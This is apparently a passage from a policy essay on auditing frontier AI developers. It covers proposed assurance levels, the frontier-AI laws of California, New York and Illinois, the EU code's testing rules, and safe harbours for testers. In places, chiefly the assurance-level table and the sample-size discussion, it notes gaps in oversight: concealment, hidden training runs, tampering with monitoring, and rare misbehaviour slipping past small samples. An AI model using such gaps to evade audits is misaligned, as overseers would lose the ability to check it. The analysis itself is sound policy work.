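Brundage and colleagues argue that transparency alone cannot justify trust in the most capable AI systems. Companies have good reasons to keep many relevant details confidential, and most readers could not interpret them. Published results rarely reveal the exact test conditions or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. Audits of a single product can also mislead, because a company may run a riskier version internally or for one large customer. Brundage and colleagues therefore want independent auditors to examine whole companies, using non-public records, and to publish their conclusions.

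The four proposed AI Assurance Levels (AALs) indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The forecasts in the last column date from January 2026, and those for the top two levels assume that large investments would start soon afterwards.

| Level | Duration | What auditors can use | What could still escape them | Rough cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, with some safeguards off; the model's reasoning; a few internal documents | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Now |
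| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial access to internals; samples of training and test logs; decision records; staff interviews | Hidden systems or training runs; skilled fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
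| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; inspections at short notice | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues want the most capable general-purpose systems to undergo at least an AAL-1 audit, and the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon. In an AAL-1 audit, auditors mostly take the company's statements at face value. The main difference at AAL-2 is that they repeat some of the company's internal tests and check that the model they examined is the one it deployed. The top level is meant for situations where the audit must work even against someone determined to cheat, such as an agreement between the United States and China on AI safety.

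Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors, like financial auditors, to draw an adverse conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason. This restores the pressure to disclose that Grossman and Milgrom's argument relies on, because an auditor, unlike the phone customer, will notice what is missing.

Developers can reasonably object that an audit puts their trade secrets at risk. A training method that took years to develop may fit on one page, and a rival who learned it could use it at once. Qualified auditors are scarce, so the same person may examine several competitors and unintentionally carry ideas between them. But companies already accept similar risks with financial auditors, security testers and potential buyers. In takeovers, a "clean team" reads the confidential files but takes no part in decisions where the knowledge would give an unfair advantage. AI auditors could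 work under the same restriction, with penalties for leaks.

Auditors also need to be independent of the companies that pay them. In other industries, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's annual fees counts as a threat to independence. An auditor that specialises in advanced AI could easily exceed that limit because it has few potential clients. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress by the end of 2026 towards payment systems that don't make auditors financially dependent on the companies they examine.

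A company could instead set up an internal audit department that reports directly to its board, as most listed companies do. Gomez and colleagues argue that internal auditors can get deeper and more continuous access than most outsiders, with less risk of leaks. The department would help directors who know less than their engineers, but it would do little for the public, which would have to trust the board to act on the findings.

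### What three US states require

California passed SB 53 after the governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York and Illinois followed with laws that have nearly identical definitions, duties and enforcement, though Illinois also requires an audit, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. OpenAI has endorsed this shared approach as the basis for a national standard.

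The laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and of any involvement of outside evaluators. They must also send the state regular confidential summaries of the risks from using models inside the company. The laws differ mainly in the following ways.

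| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with the framework and audit duties from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Provision for employees who report risks | Yes | No | Yes |
| First public summary of incidents | 2027 | 2028 | By January 2029 |

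An early version of New York's law included an audit and whistleblower protections, but the final version has neither, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The governor signed the final amendments in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). All three laws require a developer to warn the relevant authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

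The public learns much less from these laws than state officials do. Incident reports are exempt from public records requests, and the yearly summaries contain only anonymous totals. Developers can also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. This duty is useful because readers can see that a record exists, and a regulator or court can ask for it later.

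The definition of a critical safety incident excludes many events that outsiders would want to know about. It covers certain failures that cause death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and deception by a model that materially increases such a risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 would probably not have qualified, because they caused no known injuries or damage on that scale and Anthropic attributed them to recklessness.

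The limit of 10²⁶ operations has a similar weakness. It measures the computation used in training, so a developer with more efficient methods could release a leading model that none of the three laws covers. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definition, starting by January 2027.

Illinois is the first state to require an independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may forbid notes or copies. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer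 must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

Auditors check whether the developer has complied with the act, including whether it has followed its own framework, so a developer with an undemanding framework could pass easily. The act also lets developers choose their auditors and pay them directly, the arrangement that Brundage and colleagues want to replace. The act does not specify whether auditors may test the models, so the value of the audits may depend on what counts as "reasonably necessary".

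New York and Illinois can fine developers up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Brundage and colleagues expect an AAL-2 audit to cost about $1 million, so the fine alone gives a developer little reason to comply, and the publicity may matter more.

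### The European code of practice

Europe's code gives outside evaluators more detailed rights than the three state laws do. The code is voluntary, and developers may show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Many leading developers have committed to the code, according to Gomez and colleagues. The European Commission says its safety chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models.

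A developer that signs the *Code of Practice for GPAI* must send the EU's AI Office a report on each general-purpose AI model before releasing it. The report must include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Random selection keeps the developer from showing only its best transcripts, but five samples are too few to reveal rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves in 1% of runs, five samples have about a 5% chance of including an example. For a 95% chance, the office would need about 300 samples, and it can request more than five under the code.

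Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to or safer than one that has already passed, or the developer looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The developer must give them adequate time, computing power and information, such as the model's standing instructions, relevant training data and earlier test results. Where appropriate, it must also give them access to the model's activations, its written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards. After release, the developer must give a suitable number of evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to one with minimal safeguards.

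The code also limits what the developer can learn from its testers. In the required external tests, the developer may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs without the evaluators' permission. In testing after release, it may use the results to assess and reduce serious risks, but it needs permission to train on them. These limits directly address the leakage of test questions, but an evaluator whose queries run on the developer's servers may be unable to confirm that the developer respects them.

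Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI Code out finally* reports that industry groups called the external assessments in an earlier draft of the Code "burdensome". They also have a legal argument, since the AI Act itself allows either internal or external testing. Outside evaluators may also know a system less well than its developers do and need weeks to catch up. But a developer's own staff cannot supply an independent record of how its system behaves, and the exemptions mean that developers don't have to repeat the process for every minor model.

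### Legal protection for testers

Testers who find a flaw may fear losing their accounts or being sued. A safe harbour protects them if they follow certain rules. Under the code, a developer may not retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators for their tests or for publishing the results. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public or use their findings to make threats. They must also follow the developer's procedure for disclosing flaws, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

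This protection covers evaluators to whom the developer has given access. A hobbyist who finds a flaw through an ordinary account may not be protected. Extending the protection to everyone would produce many more records that developers don't control, but criminals could then describe their attacks as research. Brundage and colleagues propose narrower safe harbours for people who act in good faith and follow established practice, and they warn against leaving victims with nobody to hold liable. For example, a tester who copies the private chats of thousands of users should not escape responsibility for leaking them.

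### Checking a system without copying it

Security is a serious objection to deep access. A thief who copies a model's weights can run it without any safeguards, and the developer can't take the copy back. Each additional person with access adds a risk of theft, and a version with minimal safeguards could help someone plan an attack. Gomez and colleagues accept that more technical information both improves an audit and increases the security risk.

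An auditor rarely needs a copy of the model, and can instead use the secure rooms and restricted interfaces that Casper and colleagues suggest. Audits can also improve security by finding weaknesses that the company has missed. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have stolen research secrets from at least two leading AI companies, and that a company may protect its public product well but its internal systems poorly.

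Secure technology can also keep the developer from seeing the auditor's questions. OpenMined has tested its PySyft software with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute on chips that can process data in a sealed area, which keeps each side's material hidden from the other. Brundage and colleagues report that these trials had used only small systems that were not in commercial use. Sealed tests suit auditors who already know what to ask better than those who are exploring, because investigators often decide on their next question after reading an unexpected transcript.

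### Giving the stronger side less

Most of these rules give the weaker side more information, but rules can also take records away from the stronger side or restrict how it uses them. In June 2026 New York's legislature passed the One Fair Price Act, which would stop retailers from using personal data to set individual prices, with exceptions for common discounts such as loyalty programmes. The state's existing law only requires retailers to disclose such pricing. According to O'Donnell Solutions' *2026 End-of-Session Legislative Summary* (2026), the bill passed the Senate 39–21 and the Assembly 100–42, and amendments addressing industry's concerns were expected.

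Banning sellers from keeping records can be worse for buyers than requiring sellers to disclose that they keep them. In the earlier two-period sale, where half the buyers valued the good at 10 and half at 4, each high-value buyer gained 6 if she knew the seller kept records and nothing if the seller had none.

The result reverses if the other half value the good at 6. A seller without records would then charge everyone 6 in both periods, because selling to all buyers at 6 brings in more than selling to half at 10. Each high-value buyer would gain 8 in total. With records and unsuspecting buyers, the seller would charge 10 first and then 10 or 6 depending on the record, and high-value buyers would gain nothing. If they all understood a notice about the records, they would refuse to pay more than 6 in the first period and gain 8 again. Here, a ban protects buyers who ignore or misunderstand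 the notice.

Letting people see their own profiles falls between these approaches. It lets a person correct mistakes and decide how to behave, though the business still holds just as much data. In Bonatti and Cisternas's model, consumers did better when they could see their scores than when only firms could. Businesses object that people who understand a score will manipulate it, and that an impostor could request someone else's file. To limit these risks, a business can check identities before it answers and reveal which facts counted but not their exact weights. The phone customer would still learn nothing about how the company treats other customers.

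Deleting records can also hurt the weaker side. If the phone company kept no transcripts, it could not exploit the customer's habit of giving up, but neither she nor an auditor could later prove that the agent had treated her unfairly. Restricting how records are used avoids much of this conflict. The New York bill restricts how retailers use personal data rather than whether they keep it, and Europe's code lets developers use some test results for safety but not for training. A similar rule for disputes would let the phone company keep the customer's transcript for a court or an auditor, but not use it to decide how firmly to refuse her next request.
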